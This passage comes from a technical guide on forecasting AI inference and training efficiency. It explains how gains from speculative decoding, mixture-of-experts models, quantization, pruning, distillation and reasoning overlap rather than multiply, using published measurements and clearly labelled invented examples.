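| Drafting method | Tokens kept per pass | Tokens per second | Gain over no drafting |
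|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 35.3 | 1x |
| EAGLE-2, tree of 48 tokens | 3.81 | 63.4 | 1.80x |
| EAGLE-2, tree of 32 tokens | 3.57 | 74.9 | 2.12x |
| Chain of 7 guesses from an 8-billion-parameter model | 5.09 | 81.5 | 2.31x |
| Two-stage method | 5.28 | 98.2 | 2.78x |

The larger tree keeps 7% more tokens per pass than the smaller one but is 15% slower, because the large model has more to check. Zhang and colleagues designed their two-stage method to avoid this problem by having a small model check the tree and pass a short chain of guesses to the large model.

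The improvement from 1.80x to 2.78x shows that an overlap can shrink when engineers design around it, so a forecaster should be wary of treating a measured overlap as permanent. The forecaster also shouldn't count the two-stage method as a new 1.5x technique on top of speculative decoding, because it partly recovers a gain that is already included if speculative decoding was counted at its full speedup.

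Speculative decoding usually helps even less as the number of users grows. *AgentSpec* (2026) tested EAGLE-3, the successor to EAGLE-2, with Qwen3-8B on coding tasks in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. EAGLE-3 gave a speedup of more than 2.5x at a batch size of 1 but slowed generation at batch sizes above 32.

This rule does not always hold. In *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale*, the speedup for Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, fell as the batch grew, but Llama 3.1 8B gained more at large batch sizes than at small ones. The simple formula doesn't predict the 8B result, so it cannot replace a measurement on the system in question. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied several drafting methods in vLLM and found that checking the guesses with the large model took most of the time, and that measured speedups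 were well below the theoretical maximum. The number of accepted guesses, which papers on drafting often emphasise, is therefore a poor substitute for a measured gain.

### Speculative decoding with mixtures of experts

A dense model reads all its weights whether it checks one token or four. In a mixture of experts, different tokens often need different experts, so checking guesses can increase W and remove part of the saving from using experts.

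Huang's team gives a formula for the expected number of active experts in a layer. If the layer has E experts, each token uses K of them, and the choices are random and independent, then t tokens activate

E × [1 − (1 − K/E)^t]

Mixtral-8x7B has 8 experts per layer and uses 2 for each token. Four tokens together activate 5.5 experts per layer on average, so the chip reads about 2.7 times as many expert weights as it does for one token.

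*Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts* (Saxena, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) measured speculative decoding for a single user on an Nvidia workstation card. The guesses were likely continuations copied from earlier text. For the dense model Llama-3-8B, checking the guesses lengthened a pass by at most 3%, and speculative decoding gave a speedup of 1.4x to 1.8x. For the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral, checking seven guesses made a pass take 2.3 times as long on coding tasks and 3 times as long on mathematics. Each coding pass produced 3.2 times as many tokens, so the net speedup on code was only 3.2 / 2.3, or 1.4x. With three guesses, Mixtral ran 39% faster on code and 54% slower on mathematics.

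A forecaster who multiplied the dense model's 1.4x to 1.8x by the gain from a mixture of experts would therefore get the direction wrong for some tasks.

#### More users can help

The formula for active experts also predicts that the problem fades as the batch grows. Qwen2-57B-A14B has 64 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token. With 32 users, an ordinary pass already activates about 63 of the 64, so checking extra guesses requires reading almost no additional experts. Huang and colleagues found that the speedup rose with batch size to a peak of 2.29x on coding tasks, then fell as arithmetic became the limit.

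By the same calculation, a chip serving 32 users at once reads 63 experts, compared with 8 for a single user, so the mixture of experts loses almost all its saving in memory reads. It still saves arithmetic, because each token passes through only 8 experts. Batching and mixtures of experts therefore overlap in the bytes they save, and a cost forecast for a busy data centre cannot use the active-parameter count to estimate the weights read per pass.

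#### Newer models and smaller experts

In *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*, Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026) tested ten mixture-of-experts models on H100 and B200 chips, guessing three tokens at a time. Older designs with a few large experts, such as Mixtral, followed the pattern in which the speedup rises and then falls as batch size grows. Many newer models with lots of small experts sped up most at or near a batch size of 1, where the byte count predicts that speculative decoding will do badly.

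One reason is that neighbouring tokens tend to use the same experts. In Qwen3-30B, which picks 8 of 128 experts for each token, four tokens activated 19.5 experts on average, compared with 29.1 if the choices had been random.

The other reason is that running time was not proportional to bytes. Experts make up 67% of this model's weights but took only 33% of the running time in its 8-bit version on an H100, because the chip read them at a much higher rate than the attention weights. Based on bytes alone, checking four tokens should take 1.96 times as long as processing one. It took 1.59 times as long with 16-bit weights and 1.22 times as long with 8-bit weights.

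Quantization thus made checking relatively faster, the opposite of what Zhang's team found. If the model accepts the same number of guesses and drafting takes negligible time, going to 8 bits raises the gain from speculative decoding by 30% (1.59 / 1.22). Ranjan and colleagues think this is partly because smaller experts fit better in fast on-chip memory, where they can be reused when several tokens need them. The two results are compatible because Ranjan's team checked 4 tokens at a time in a mixture of experts with 8-bit weights, while Zhang's team checked up to 60 in a dense model with 4-bit weights. A table entry such as "speculative decoding and quantization: overlap 30%" would be wrong for at least one of these setups.

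#### When fewer bytes take longer

The number of active experts can still predict checking time accurately after calibration on the machine being used. In *The Limits of Speculation*, Amankulov and Mamatin (2026) timed 925,752 checking passes of Qwen3-Coder-30B on one A100 with a single user. The number of distinct experts was the best single predictor of checking time. A formula that also included the text length and the number of tokens checked had an average error below 0.6%, but its coefficients apply only to that model, chip and software.

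Software matters because it decides how the chip reads each expert. Lan (2026), in *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, compared two methods. One reads an expert again for every token that needs it, and the other groups the tokens so that it reads each expert once. The second method needs fewer bytes but moves them more slowly, so it is faster only if

share of the bytes < share of the bandwidth

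For the small mixture-of-experts model OLMoE on an Nvidia graphics card, grouping two tokens cut the requested bytes to 82% of the original but also cut the effective bandwidth to 75%, so the expert calculation took about 9% longer. Grouping eight tokens cut the bytes to 50% and the bandwidth to 58%, so the calculation took about 14% less time.

On the systems Lan tested, grouping tokens saved time only once each pass held at least 5 to 8 of them, depending on the system, and on some systems it never did. With a real draft model on an Apple M4 Max chip, generation without speculation was fastest for 33 of 37 prompts. A speculative-decoding gain measured in a data centre may therefore not belong in a forecast of laptop speed.

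### Smaller caches and redesigned attention

Redesigned attention and cache quantization both reduce C, so we can multiply their savings in bytes. For example, the reduction of about 50x in *DeepSeek-V4* includes just under 2x from 8-bit storage, leaving just over 25x for the redesigned attention.

The time savings are smaller because C is only one term of the formula. In case A with 4-bit weights, halving the original 4 GB cache cuts the time from 8 to 6 ms, a gain of 1.33x. Once redesigned attention has shrunk the cache to 0.5 GB, halving it cuts the time from 4.5 to 4.25 ms, a gain of only 1.06x.

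Sparse attention further weakens the link between the two kinds of saving because it reads only part of the stored cache. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 38 of the 40 layers use compressed sparse attention, and the other two attend only to a window of recent tokens. Storing each entry in fewer bits shrinks the whole cache but speeds up only the reads that sparse attention still makes. *DeepSeek-V4* also selects fewer entries than its predecessor, which improves efficiency on short and medium texts without shrinking the cache.

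*NVFP4-MLA* (2026) measured such a combination by adding a 4-bit cache and 4-bit attention arithmetic to latent attention, which stores one compact record per token instead of full sets of keys and values. The attention step ran up to 2.82x faster than in an 8-bit version. Tokens per chip when serving DeepSeek-R1 rose by much less, 26.7% on average for one workload and 39.9% for another, with a maximum of 2.30x. This is consistent with the formula, which predicts a smaller overall gain when the faster step takes up only part of the time. If attention took 40% of the time in a pass (an invented share), making it 2.82x faster would make the whole pass 1.35x faster.

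As the batch grows, the gain from a smaller cache tends to increase, while the gain from smaller weights tends to disappear. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) compared 4-bit and 8-bit caches on Nvidia's H100 generation of chips. Its 4-bit software was about as fast as 8-bit at a batch size of 1 and 1.12x to 1.64x faster at batch sizes of 8 and above. But vLLM's 4-bit software was 1.4 to 2.3 times slower than 8-bit at those larger sizes.

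*Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) shows that a cut in bytes may not bring an equal cut in time. Its method avoids storing the same cache data twice. In three families of 8-bit attention software, removing a given fraction of the bytes cut the time that grows with text length by only about a fifth of that fraction. Halving the bytes would therefore cut that time by about 10%.

Case A would change considerably if cache time fell by only a fifth as much as cache bytes. An eightfold smaller cache removes 87.5% of the cache bytes, but it would then remove only 17.5% of the cache time, leaving 3.3 ms. The joint gain with 4-bit weights would be 20 / 7.3, or 2.7x, instead of 4.44x. This would still slightly exceed the pair's product of 2.6x, but the cache redesign would contribute very little. The example shows how much a forecast can depend on assuming that time falls in proportion to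 bytes. A fifth is not a general conversion rate, though, because the measurement covers one attention design with an unusually simple change.

### When saving memory also saves time

Some gains come from fitting more into memory, which the formula includes only through N. In *ReQAT* (2026), 4-bit weights and arithmetic on a B200 produced 1.8 to 1.9 times as many tokens per second as 16-bit when both versions fitted in memory at the same batch size. With longer outputs, the 16-bit version ran out of room for its cache and had to use smaller batches, while the 4-bit version could keep a batch of 256 up to 8,000 output tokens. The 4-bit version's advantage then rose to as much as 3.13x. A forecaster who lists this 3.13x and then adds a gain for the larger batches that 4-bit storage allows counts those batches twice.

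A smaller model may also need fewer chips. Llama-3.1-70B takes 140 GB at 16 bits, so it needs at least two 80 GB A100s. At 4 bits, its weights take 35 GB and fit on one. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) argues that removing the communication between chips can raise output by more than the quantization itself does, and that studies of quantization alone miss this effect.

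Such a gain appears only when the model crosses a threshold. If one technique cut the 140 GB to 90 GB and another, used alone, cut it to 100 GB, neither would remove the second chip. Together they might reach 64 GB, which would fit on one chip if the cache were small enough. The saving would not show up in either separate test, so the joint gain could exceed the product of the two measured gains. Shrinking the weights further to 32 GB would not remove another chip, because only one would be left.

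## Find the gains that draw on the same capability

Pruning half of a model's weights halves its memory, and quantizing the rest from 16 to 4 bits cuts the remaining memory to a quarter. These savings multiply exactly, to 8x, but the two methods overlap in their effect on answer quality. A trained model usually has some spare capacity, both in weights that hardly affect its output and in unneeded precision within each weight. Pruning and quantization both use up this spare capacity, so a model that has already undergone one may lose more quality from the other.

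The forecaster can again express the lost quality as the increase in model size needed to recover it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pruned model must be 1.3 times as large to recover its old score, and a 4-bit model 1.1 times as large. The separate gains are then 2 / 1.3 = 1.54x and 4 / 1.1 = 3.64x, which multiply to 5.6x. If a model that is both pruned and quantized must be 1.6 times as large, the joint gain is 8 / 1.6 = 5x.

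### Pruning and quantization

*Effective Interplay Between Sparsity and Quantization* (Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) examines this pair mathematically and experimentally. It defines a technique's error as the difference between the original numbers and the numbers the technique produces. Two techniques are "orthogonal" if, whichever is applied first, the size of their joint error never exceeds the sum of the sizes of their separate errors.

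The proof covers pruning that removes the smallest numbers and a common kind of quantization, in which the largest number in each block sets the rounding scale. In a hypothetical block of four weights, quantization rounds each weight to a whole number, and pruning keeps the two largest.

| Invented block | Weights | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7, 3.4, 2.6, 0.2 | 0 |
| Quantized only | 7, 3, 3, 0 | 1.0 |
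| Pruned only | 7, 3.4, 0, 0 | 2.8 |
| Pruned, then quantized | 7, 3, 0, 0 | 3.2 |
| Quantized, then pruned | 7, 0, 3, 0 | 4.0 |

The separate errors add up to 3.8. Pruning before rounding produces a smaller error than that, and Harma's team proves that pruning first never produces an error above the sum. Pruning doesn't remove the largest weight, so the rounding scale stays the same and the surviving weights round as they would have without pruning.

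Quantizing before pruning can cause more error than the sum of the two separate errors. Rounding turns 3.4 and 2.6 into the same number, so pruning may then delete the larger weight instead of the smaller one. The extra error is at most twice the largest possible rounding error for each weight pruned, which comes to 2 for this block. The actual excess is 0.2.

#### Why the better order still adds error

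A model multiplies its weights by activations and adds up the results, an operation called a dot product. If all four activations in the invented block equal 1, the correct result is 13.2. Quantization alone gives 13.0, an error of 0.2, and pruning alone gives 10.4, an error of 2.8. Pruning and then quantizing gives 10.0, an error of 3.2, which is more than the sum of the separate errors, 3.0.

This happens because errors in a dot product can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. Quantization alone rounded 3.4 down and 2.6 up by the same amount. Once pruning has removed the 2.6, nothing offsets the error from rounding the 3.4. Rounding the activations adds a second, usually smaller, interaction with the pruned weights. The theorem shows only that extra error can occur in a dot product, so its size in a real model has to be measured.

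#### Tests on OPT and LLaMA

Harma and colleagues tested language models from 125 million to 8 billion parameters, with several 8-bit and 6-bit formats for both weights and activations. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The table shows results for their most damaging combination, a 6-bit format with two of every four weights removed, and in every case the pruning came first.

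| Model | Uncompressed | 6-bit only | Pruned only | Expected if errors add | Measured with both | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 27.65 | 29.91 | 31.89 | 34.15 | 34.58 | 1% |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 11.20 | 15.48 | 15.82 | 16.98 | 7% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.12 | 5.24 | 9.30 | 9.42 | 10.68 | 13% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 5.53 | 5.87 | 13.07 | 13.41 | 13.64 | 2% |

The 13% is the largest excess among the language models. The same combination applied in the wrong order gave LLaMA-2-7B a perplexity of 18.64. With 8-bit formats, the measured perplexity was usually close to the expected value and in a few cases slightly below it.

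The paper concludes that larger models tolerate the combination better. This is true of most pairings of the two OPT models, but in the pairing shown in the table, OPT-6.7B has a larger excess than OPT-125M. A forecaster shouldn't assume that size alone removes the overlap.

The excess is also a small part of the damage. Pruning alone nearly doubled LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity, even with retraining afterward, so removing half the weights is far from a 2x gain at fixed capability, with or without quantization.

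Errors from different techniques add up even when the techniques are orthogonal. If the forecast permits a one-point drop in score, and two papers each report a one-point drop for their technique, using both would probably exceed the limit. The sum of the separate errors is a useful first estimate, and Harma's team recommends using it to narrow down which combinations to test.

The paper reports that 50% pruning and 6-bit storage together reduce memory 10.7x compared with 32-bit weights. Most forecasts start with 16-bit weights, and compared with those the reduction is 5.3x.

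### Small models trained on a lot of text

Each technique on its own degraded LLaMA-3-8B more than LLaMA-2-7B. For example, 6-bit storage raised perplexity by 0.34 for LLaMA-3-8B, compared with 0.12 for LLaMA-2-7B. The models differ in several ways, including that Meta trained the newer generation on much more text. According to two papers from November 2024, longer training leaves a model with less spare capacity to lose.

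This matters because developers often train small models on far more than the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that makes best use of training compute. They do so because a smaller model trained on more text costs less to run. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) puts Llama-3-8B at about 2,000 tokens per parameter. If such models lose more when quantized, the gains from longer training and quantization are sub-multiplicative.

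Kumar's team trained 465 models, most of them with 30 to 220 million parameters, and quantized them afterwards. They describe the damage with a formula:

extra loss = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

Loss is the average prediction error per token, D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters and P is the number of bits per weight after quantization. The other letters are fitted constants. Since the fitted values of a and b are similar, the damage from quantization depends roughly on D/N, the number of training tokens per parameter. Beyond some amount of training text, this damage grows faster than the model improves, so further training makes the quantized model worse.

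*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with larger models. It quantized more than 1,500 copies of the Pythia models, which their developers had saved throughout training. The copies had 160 million to 12 billion parameters and had been trained on up to 206 billion tokens. In the paper's fitted formula, doubling the training tokens multiplies the extra loss by 1.44, and going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies it by almost 5. The paper then calculates how much training would bring the extra loss to 0.2, the level at which the probability a model assigns to the correct next token falls to about 80% of its value before quantization.

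| Parameters | Tokens until 3-bit extra loss is 0.2 | Tokens until 4-bit extra loss is 0.2 | 4-bit case, tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1,400 |
| 7 billion | 0.3 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 640 |
| 70 billion | 1.0 trillion | 17.3 trillion | 250 |
| 405 billion | 2.6 trillion | 48.5 trillion | 120 |

The last column, calculated by division, shows that the two papers conflict. If the damage depended only on tokens per parameter, as Kumar's formula roughly implies, the column would have the same number in every row.

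The predictions also look too pessimistic. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, the second paper's formula gives an extra loss of about 0.4 at 4 bits, which would cut the probability of the correct token by a third. 4-bit versions of small, heavily trained models probably wouldn't be so popular if they were that bad. The prediction extrapolates from 206 billion tokens to 16 trillion, and the paper lists its short training runs as a limitation.

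#### The learning rate

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) offer a different explanation in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. They quantized hundreds of saved copies from six families of openly documented models, with up to 32 billion parameters and trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. The damage from quantization depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training.

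The 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 shows the pattern most clearly. Its developers held the learning rate constant for most of its 11 trillion training tokens, and the quantization error rose early on, then stayed roughly level. The error rose sharply when they lowered the rate. In a controlled test with a 160-million-parameter model, runs of 10 to 100 billion tokens ended with comparable errors.

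Catalan-Tatjer's team also repeated Kumar's experiment. When the learning rate fell gradually throughout training, as in Kumar's schedule, the damage again grew with the number of tokens. When the rate stayed constant until a short final decline, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow at all in a 160-million-parameter one.

This is good evidence against treating training length as the sole cause. It is weaker evidence of how much length matters in large models, because the controlled tests were small and the large models differed in more than their learning rates. The forecaster can partly avoid the dispute by using quantization losses measured on finished models, because a copy saved halfway through training may look much easier to quantize than the model the developer releases. A yearly penalty on quantization to account for growing training sets would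 be hard to justify.

Developers may also be able to reduce the overlap. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that higher learning rates gave smaller quantization errors at similar quality. Averaging the weights of several saved copies of a model also helped. After 3-bit quantization, an averaged model did better than models trained with the usual final decline in learning rate, although it did worse at full precision.

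### Models released in 4-bit form

Developers can also train a model at low precision from the start, so that it learns weights that work with few bits. The released model's efficiency already includes the gain from quantization. DeepSeek's V4 models, for example, store their expert weights in 4 bits.

The weights of a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, all stored in 4 bits, occupy 50 GB. A forecaster who looks up that file size and applies "4x from quantization" counts the quantization gain twice and gets 12.5 GB, or 1 bit per weight. A forecaster who starts from the parameter count avoids this error only by first calculating the 16-bit size, 200 GB, and then applying the 4x once.

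A trend can contain the same mistake. If last year's models came as 16-bit files and this year's come as 4-bit files, the fall in file size includes a one-off gain of up to 4x.

#### Where the lost quality goes

Low-precision training still costs something. Kumar and colleagues describe the cost as a smaller effective parameter count:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/c))

where P is now the number of bits used in training and c is another fitted constant. A model with N parameters at low precision performs like a smaller model at high precision. Activations and the KV cache each contribute a similar factor, and the experiments support multiplying the three. If each left 90% of the effective parameters (an invented figure), all three together would leave 73%.

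If a model is released in 4-bit form, its published test scores already reflect the loss from quantization, so the forecaster can pair them with its published size without a separate correction. The scores for an ordinary 16-bit model were measured on the full-size version and may not hold after it is quantized.

Kumar's team expected the gain to run out at about 4 bits. In their fit, training below that level requires more than four times as many parameters to keep the same loss. A 3-bit weight is 5.3 times smaller than a 16-bit one, so with four times as many weights the memory saving would be only 1.33x. They estimated the best training precision at 7 to 8 bits. These figures come from one fixed architecture and models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, and the team says that changing the architecture can recover much of the lost performance. DeepSeek's use of 4-bit experts also suggests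 that 7 to 8 bits is not a fixed limit.

Training a model at 4 bits doesn't protect it from further quantization to 3 bits. In Kumar's tests, models trained at lower precision generally lost less when quantized, and by definition lost nothing when run at their training precision. But the damage quickly approached its full size once the running precision fell below the training precision.

Several later papers suggest that long training is still a problem at low precision. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found that 4-bit error grew with the number of training tokens even when the model was trained at 4 bits. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found a limit beyond which more data made a low-precision model worse, although a larger model or more bits raised the limit. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* found that its own versions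 of BitNet, a design with weights of less than 2 bits, kept up with 16-bit models early in training and then fell behind, though later than models quantized after training would have.

*Beyond Outliers* (2025) summarizes how much 4-bit training degrades a model in one number, the effective parameter capacity that remains, and finds that this number also depends on the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights.

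Most of this evidence comes from small models. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* used models with 74 million to 973 million parameters. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (October 2026) fitted one of its formulas to models with 30 million to 100 million parameters. A developer's measurements of the model being forecast are better evidence than any of these formulas.

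### Distillation depends on the teacher

Distillation gives a small model capability from a teacher model, so the gain depends on how good the teacher is and whose budget covers it. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) measured this at Apple with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The students learned from the teacher's predicted probabilities for each next token, on up to 512 billion tokens of text.

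They found that the teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's own loss. Their formula has the form

student loss = teacher loss + imitation gap

The gap shrinks if the student has more parameters or sees more tokens, and it grows if the teacher becomes too good for the student to imitate. An invented student shows how the two terms interact:

| Teacher loss (invented case) | Imitation gap | Student loss |
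|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 0.10 | 2.90 |
| 2.5 | 0.22 | 2.72 |
| 2.3 | 0.36 | 2.66 |
| 2.1 | 0.60 | 2.70 |

The first two improvements in the teacher help the student, but the third makes the student worse. Apple's team observed this effect, known as the capacity gap, in experiments where the best teacher for a small student was weaker than the best teacher for a large one. So even if the largest models keep improving, a student of fixed size won't necessarily keep benefiting at the same rate.

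#### The cost of the teacher

Whether distillation saves training compute depends on which compute the forecaster counts. Running a model takes roughly 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training takes roughly 6. In a hypothetical example, a student with 1 billion parameters learns from 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 140 billion tokens.

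| Costs included (invented case) | Operations | Relative to the student alone |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 0.6 × 10²¹ | 1x |
| Also running the teacher | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 3.3x |
| Also training the teacher | 7.9 × 10²¹ | 13x |
| The same, with ten students sharing the teacher's training | 2.6 × 10²¹ per student | 4.3x |

Busbridge and colleagues found that if a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training always gives a better student for the same total compute. Distillation gives a better student only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only while the student's training budget is below a limit that rises with the student's size.

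A forecast of training compute has to include the teacher model, but a forecast of memory or running cost can leave it out because users never load it. A distilled model's training budget may be small because compute was already spent training the teacher, so a small budget isn't necessarily evidence of algorithmic progress.

#### What overlaps with distillation

Longer training and distillation both improve small models. In the Apple experiments, distillation produced better models when tokens were scarce, but ordinary training always caught up with enough tokens or compute. The two gains therefore overlap more as training sets grow. With an unlimited training set, the joint gain would equal the gain from longer training alone.

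This result is about predicting ordinary web text. Developers also distil by having the teacher write training examples, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. Ordinary training on more web text might not match this kind of distillation as easily, so the Apple formula may not apply to reasoning models.

A single gain can have several explanations, as the recent shrinking of large models shows. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated from prices and speeds that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. That is a ninefold reduction, although he warns that his estimate could be off by a factor of 2. He attributes the reduction to longer training, distillation, a corrected rule for balancing model size against data, the demand for fast reasoning, and synthetic data. If a forecaster credited each of the five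 with a 2x gain, the product would be 32x, more than three times the estimated reduction. Erdil considered the corrected rule a one-time effect and expected model sizes to rise again.

Any measured trend in small models already includes the effect of progress in their teachers. A forecast should therefore include a separate rate for "better frontier models" only if it estimates the small models' improvement from its individual causes, and even then the rate has to be adjusted for the capacity gap between teacher and student.

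### Reasoning and the tokens it uses

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) estimates that reasoning was worth about as much as a 10x increase in pretraining compute on science and mathematics tests, with a range of 1x to 100x. To estimate this, Epoch fitted a curve relating training compute to scores for OpenAI's GPT models, used it to find the compute needed to match the score of o1, the first reasoning model, and divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. On one science test, this gave about 9x.

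The researchers call their estimates highly uncertain. They had few models to work with, had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on, and left out other improvements in training. The gain also varies with the task. About a tenth of the benchmarks they looked at showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and the gain was small in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken. A forecast for one of those tasks shouldn't include the 10x gain.

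Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet run with and without extended thinking, and found that the extra training and the longer thinking each contributed about half of the gain. Since these contributions multiply, a 10x gain splits into about 3.2x from each.

The thinking half costs money every time someone uses the model. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens as its predecessor. Extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many.

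If parameters grow with the square root of training compute, a 10x compute-equivalent gain from reasoning corresponds roughly to a model 3.2 times smaller with the same capability. The smaller model needs less memory, but if its cost per token falls by 3.2x and it writes 20 to 60 times as many tokens, each answer costs about 6 to 19 times as much as one from the larger model without reasoning.

The comparison is less favorable than it would be for many practical uses. There may not be enough text to train the larger model, and newer reasoning models may need fewer tokens for the same problem. The comparison still rules out putting the 10x directly into a forecast of running costs.

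#### A model 8x smaller that uses 6x the tokens

In an invented case with more favourable numbers, a small reasoning model matches the accuracy of an ordinary model 8 times its size but uses 6 times as many tokens per task. Cost per token is proportional to model size.

| Quantity (invented case) | Large model | Small reasoning model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 80 GB | 10 GB | 8x |
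| Cost per token | 8 units | 1 unit | 8x |
| Tokens per task | 1,000 | 6,000 | 0.17x |
| Cost per task | 8,000 units | 6,000 units | 1.33x |

Cost per task falls by 8 / 6, or 1.33x. If the change from the first model to the second took two years, model size would have fallen by 2.8x a year, halving every 8 months. Cost per task would have fallen by 1.15x a year, halving every 58 months.

The 1.33x gain could also easily shrink or disappear. The KV cache and other overheads may not shrink in proportion to the weights. If cost per token therefore falls by only 5x, the small model costs 20% more per task (6 / 5 = 1.2). Longer answers make this more likely because they enlarge the cache. If the small model succeeds on 90% of attempts and the large one always succeeds, retries reduce the original 1.33x to 1.2x.

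#### Reasoning that arrives through distillation

A forecaster can count the same improvement under both distillation and reasoning. For example, a large reasoning model writes out solutions, and a small model trains on them and then solves problems it used to get wrong. Researchers studying distillation would compare the small model with one that never saw those solutions, while researchers studying reasoning might compare it with one that answers immediately. If each comparison shows that the new model can be 6 times smaller (an invented figure), a forecaster who multiplies the two results gets 36x from a single 6x improvement.

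The safest entry is one joint gain, "distilled reasoning", measured against the old small model and listed with the number of tokens it uses. This entry replaces the separate ones for distillation and reasoning, unless those refer to something else.

Ordinary models can also contain some of the gain from reasoning training. Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek distilled its V3 model partly from an early version of R1, its reasoning model. V3 therefore had some of that gain before DeepSeek turned it into the final R1, so comparing V3 with R1 would understate how much reasoning training contributed. A forecaster who measured progress up to V3 and then added the full gain from reasoning training would count part of that gain twice.

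#### Quantizing a reasoning model

Quantization can make a reasoning model solve fewer problems or write longer answers, and the price per token reflects neither effect. In another invented case, a 16-bit model solves 80% of problems with 1,000 tokens per attempt. Its 4-bit version costs half as much per token but solves 72%, with 1,200 tokens per attempt. Counting retries, the 16-bit model needs 1,250 tokens per solved problem (1,000 / 0.80) and the 4-bit version needs 1,667 (1,200 / 0.72). The saving per solved problem is therefore 2 × 1,250 / 1,667, or 1.5x instead of 2x.

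SmolLM3 gives some reason to check for the loss of accuracy. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues quantized it to 3 bits after each stage of its training. The damage rose sharply after the stage that taught it general reasoning, then fell again as the developers trained it to follow instructions and match human preferences. The test covered one small model at an unusually low precision and didn't measure answer length, so it can't give a correction factor for other models. To get one, the forecaster needs the solve rate and average number of tokens for both the original and the quantized model, on the same problems and with the same token limit.

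## Test the techniques together and divide the credit

*SimpleTool* (2026) describes a way for a language model to write function calls (structured requests to other software) with far fewer tokens. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the method saves a factor of about 4.5, and speculative decoding cuts the number of passes by a factor of 3.24. The paper multiplies these into a "theoretical" 14.6x and leaves timing the combination to future work. A forecaster can often guess whether such a product is too high by checking whether the techniques save the same bytes or use up the same spare capacity, but finding the joint gain requires testing them together.

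### Which tests to run

At a minimum, the tester should measure the baseline, each technique alone, the full set, and the full set with each technique removed in turn. These tests cover every combination when there are two or three techniques, but fewer than a quarter of the combinations when there are six.

| Techniques | Tests in this procedure | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
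| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 6 | 14 | 64 |
| 10 | 22 | 1,024 |

Every test has to use the same capability level and the hardware and software that people will actually run. Waseem and Hassan (2026) timed models that control robots from camera images in *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* One technique, FastV, saves work by discarding some image tokens. On an H100, discarding half of them cut one model's running time by 21.4% (a 1.27x speedup) compared with ordinary attention software, but by only 6.9% (1.07x) compared with FlashAttention-2, a faster alternative that many deployed systems use. FastV has to read attention weights that FlashAttention-2 never writes to memory, so a system using FastV has to go back to the slower software.

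Repeating the baseline test shows how much of a difference could be noise. Waseem and Hassan took the median of at least 200 runs for most configurations, and one of their baselines still changed by 5.3% when they measured it again. If a joint gain falls short of the product of the separate gains by less than that, the shortfall is weak evidence of an overlap.

Each combination may also need its own settings. Gundlach and colleagues found that SGD, an older method of updating a model's weights, performed very poorly on Transformers with batches of more than 128 examples. With smaller batches and other recommended settings, it came within a factor of 2 of AdamW, the usual modern method. Comparing the two only with large batches would have greatly overstated AdamW's contribution.

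### Why adding and removing give different answers

Suppose technique A alone saves a factor of 2.5, technique B alone saves a factor of 2, and the two together save a factor of 3.5. Removing B from the pair leaves A's 2.5x, so B appears to contribute only 3.5 / 2.5, or 1.4x. Removing A leaves B's 2x, so A appears to contribute 3.5 / 2, or 1.75x.

| Invented case | A | B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
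| Each added to the baseline | 2.5x | 2x | 5x |
| Each removed from the full set | 1.75x | 1.4x | 2.45x |
| Measured together | | | 3.5x |

Measuring two techniques by adding each one alone counts their shared saving twice, and measuring them by removing each one from the pair doesn't count it at all. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) gives an extreme example from investment, in which two features of a strategy are identical and either one delivers the whole benefit. Adding each feature alone credits the pair with twice the real benefit, while removing each one alone credits the pair with nothing.

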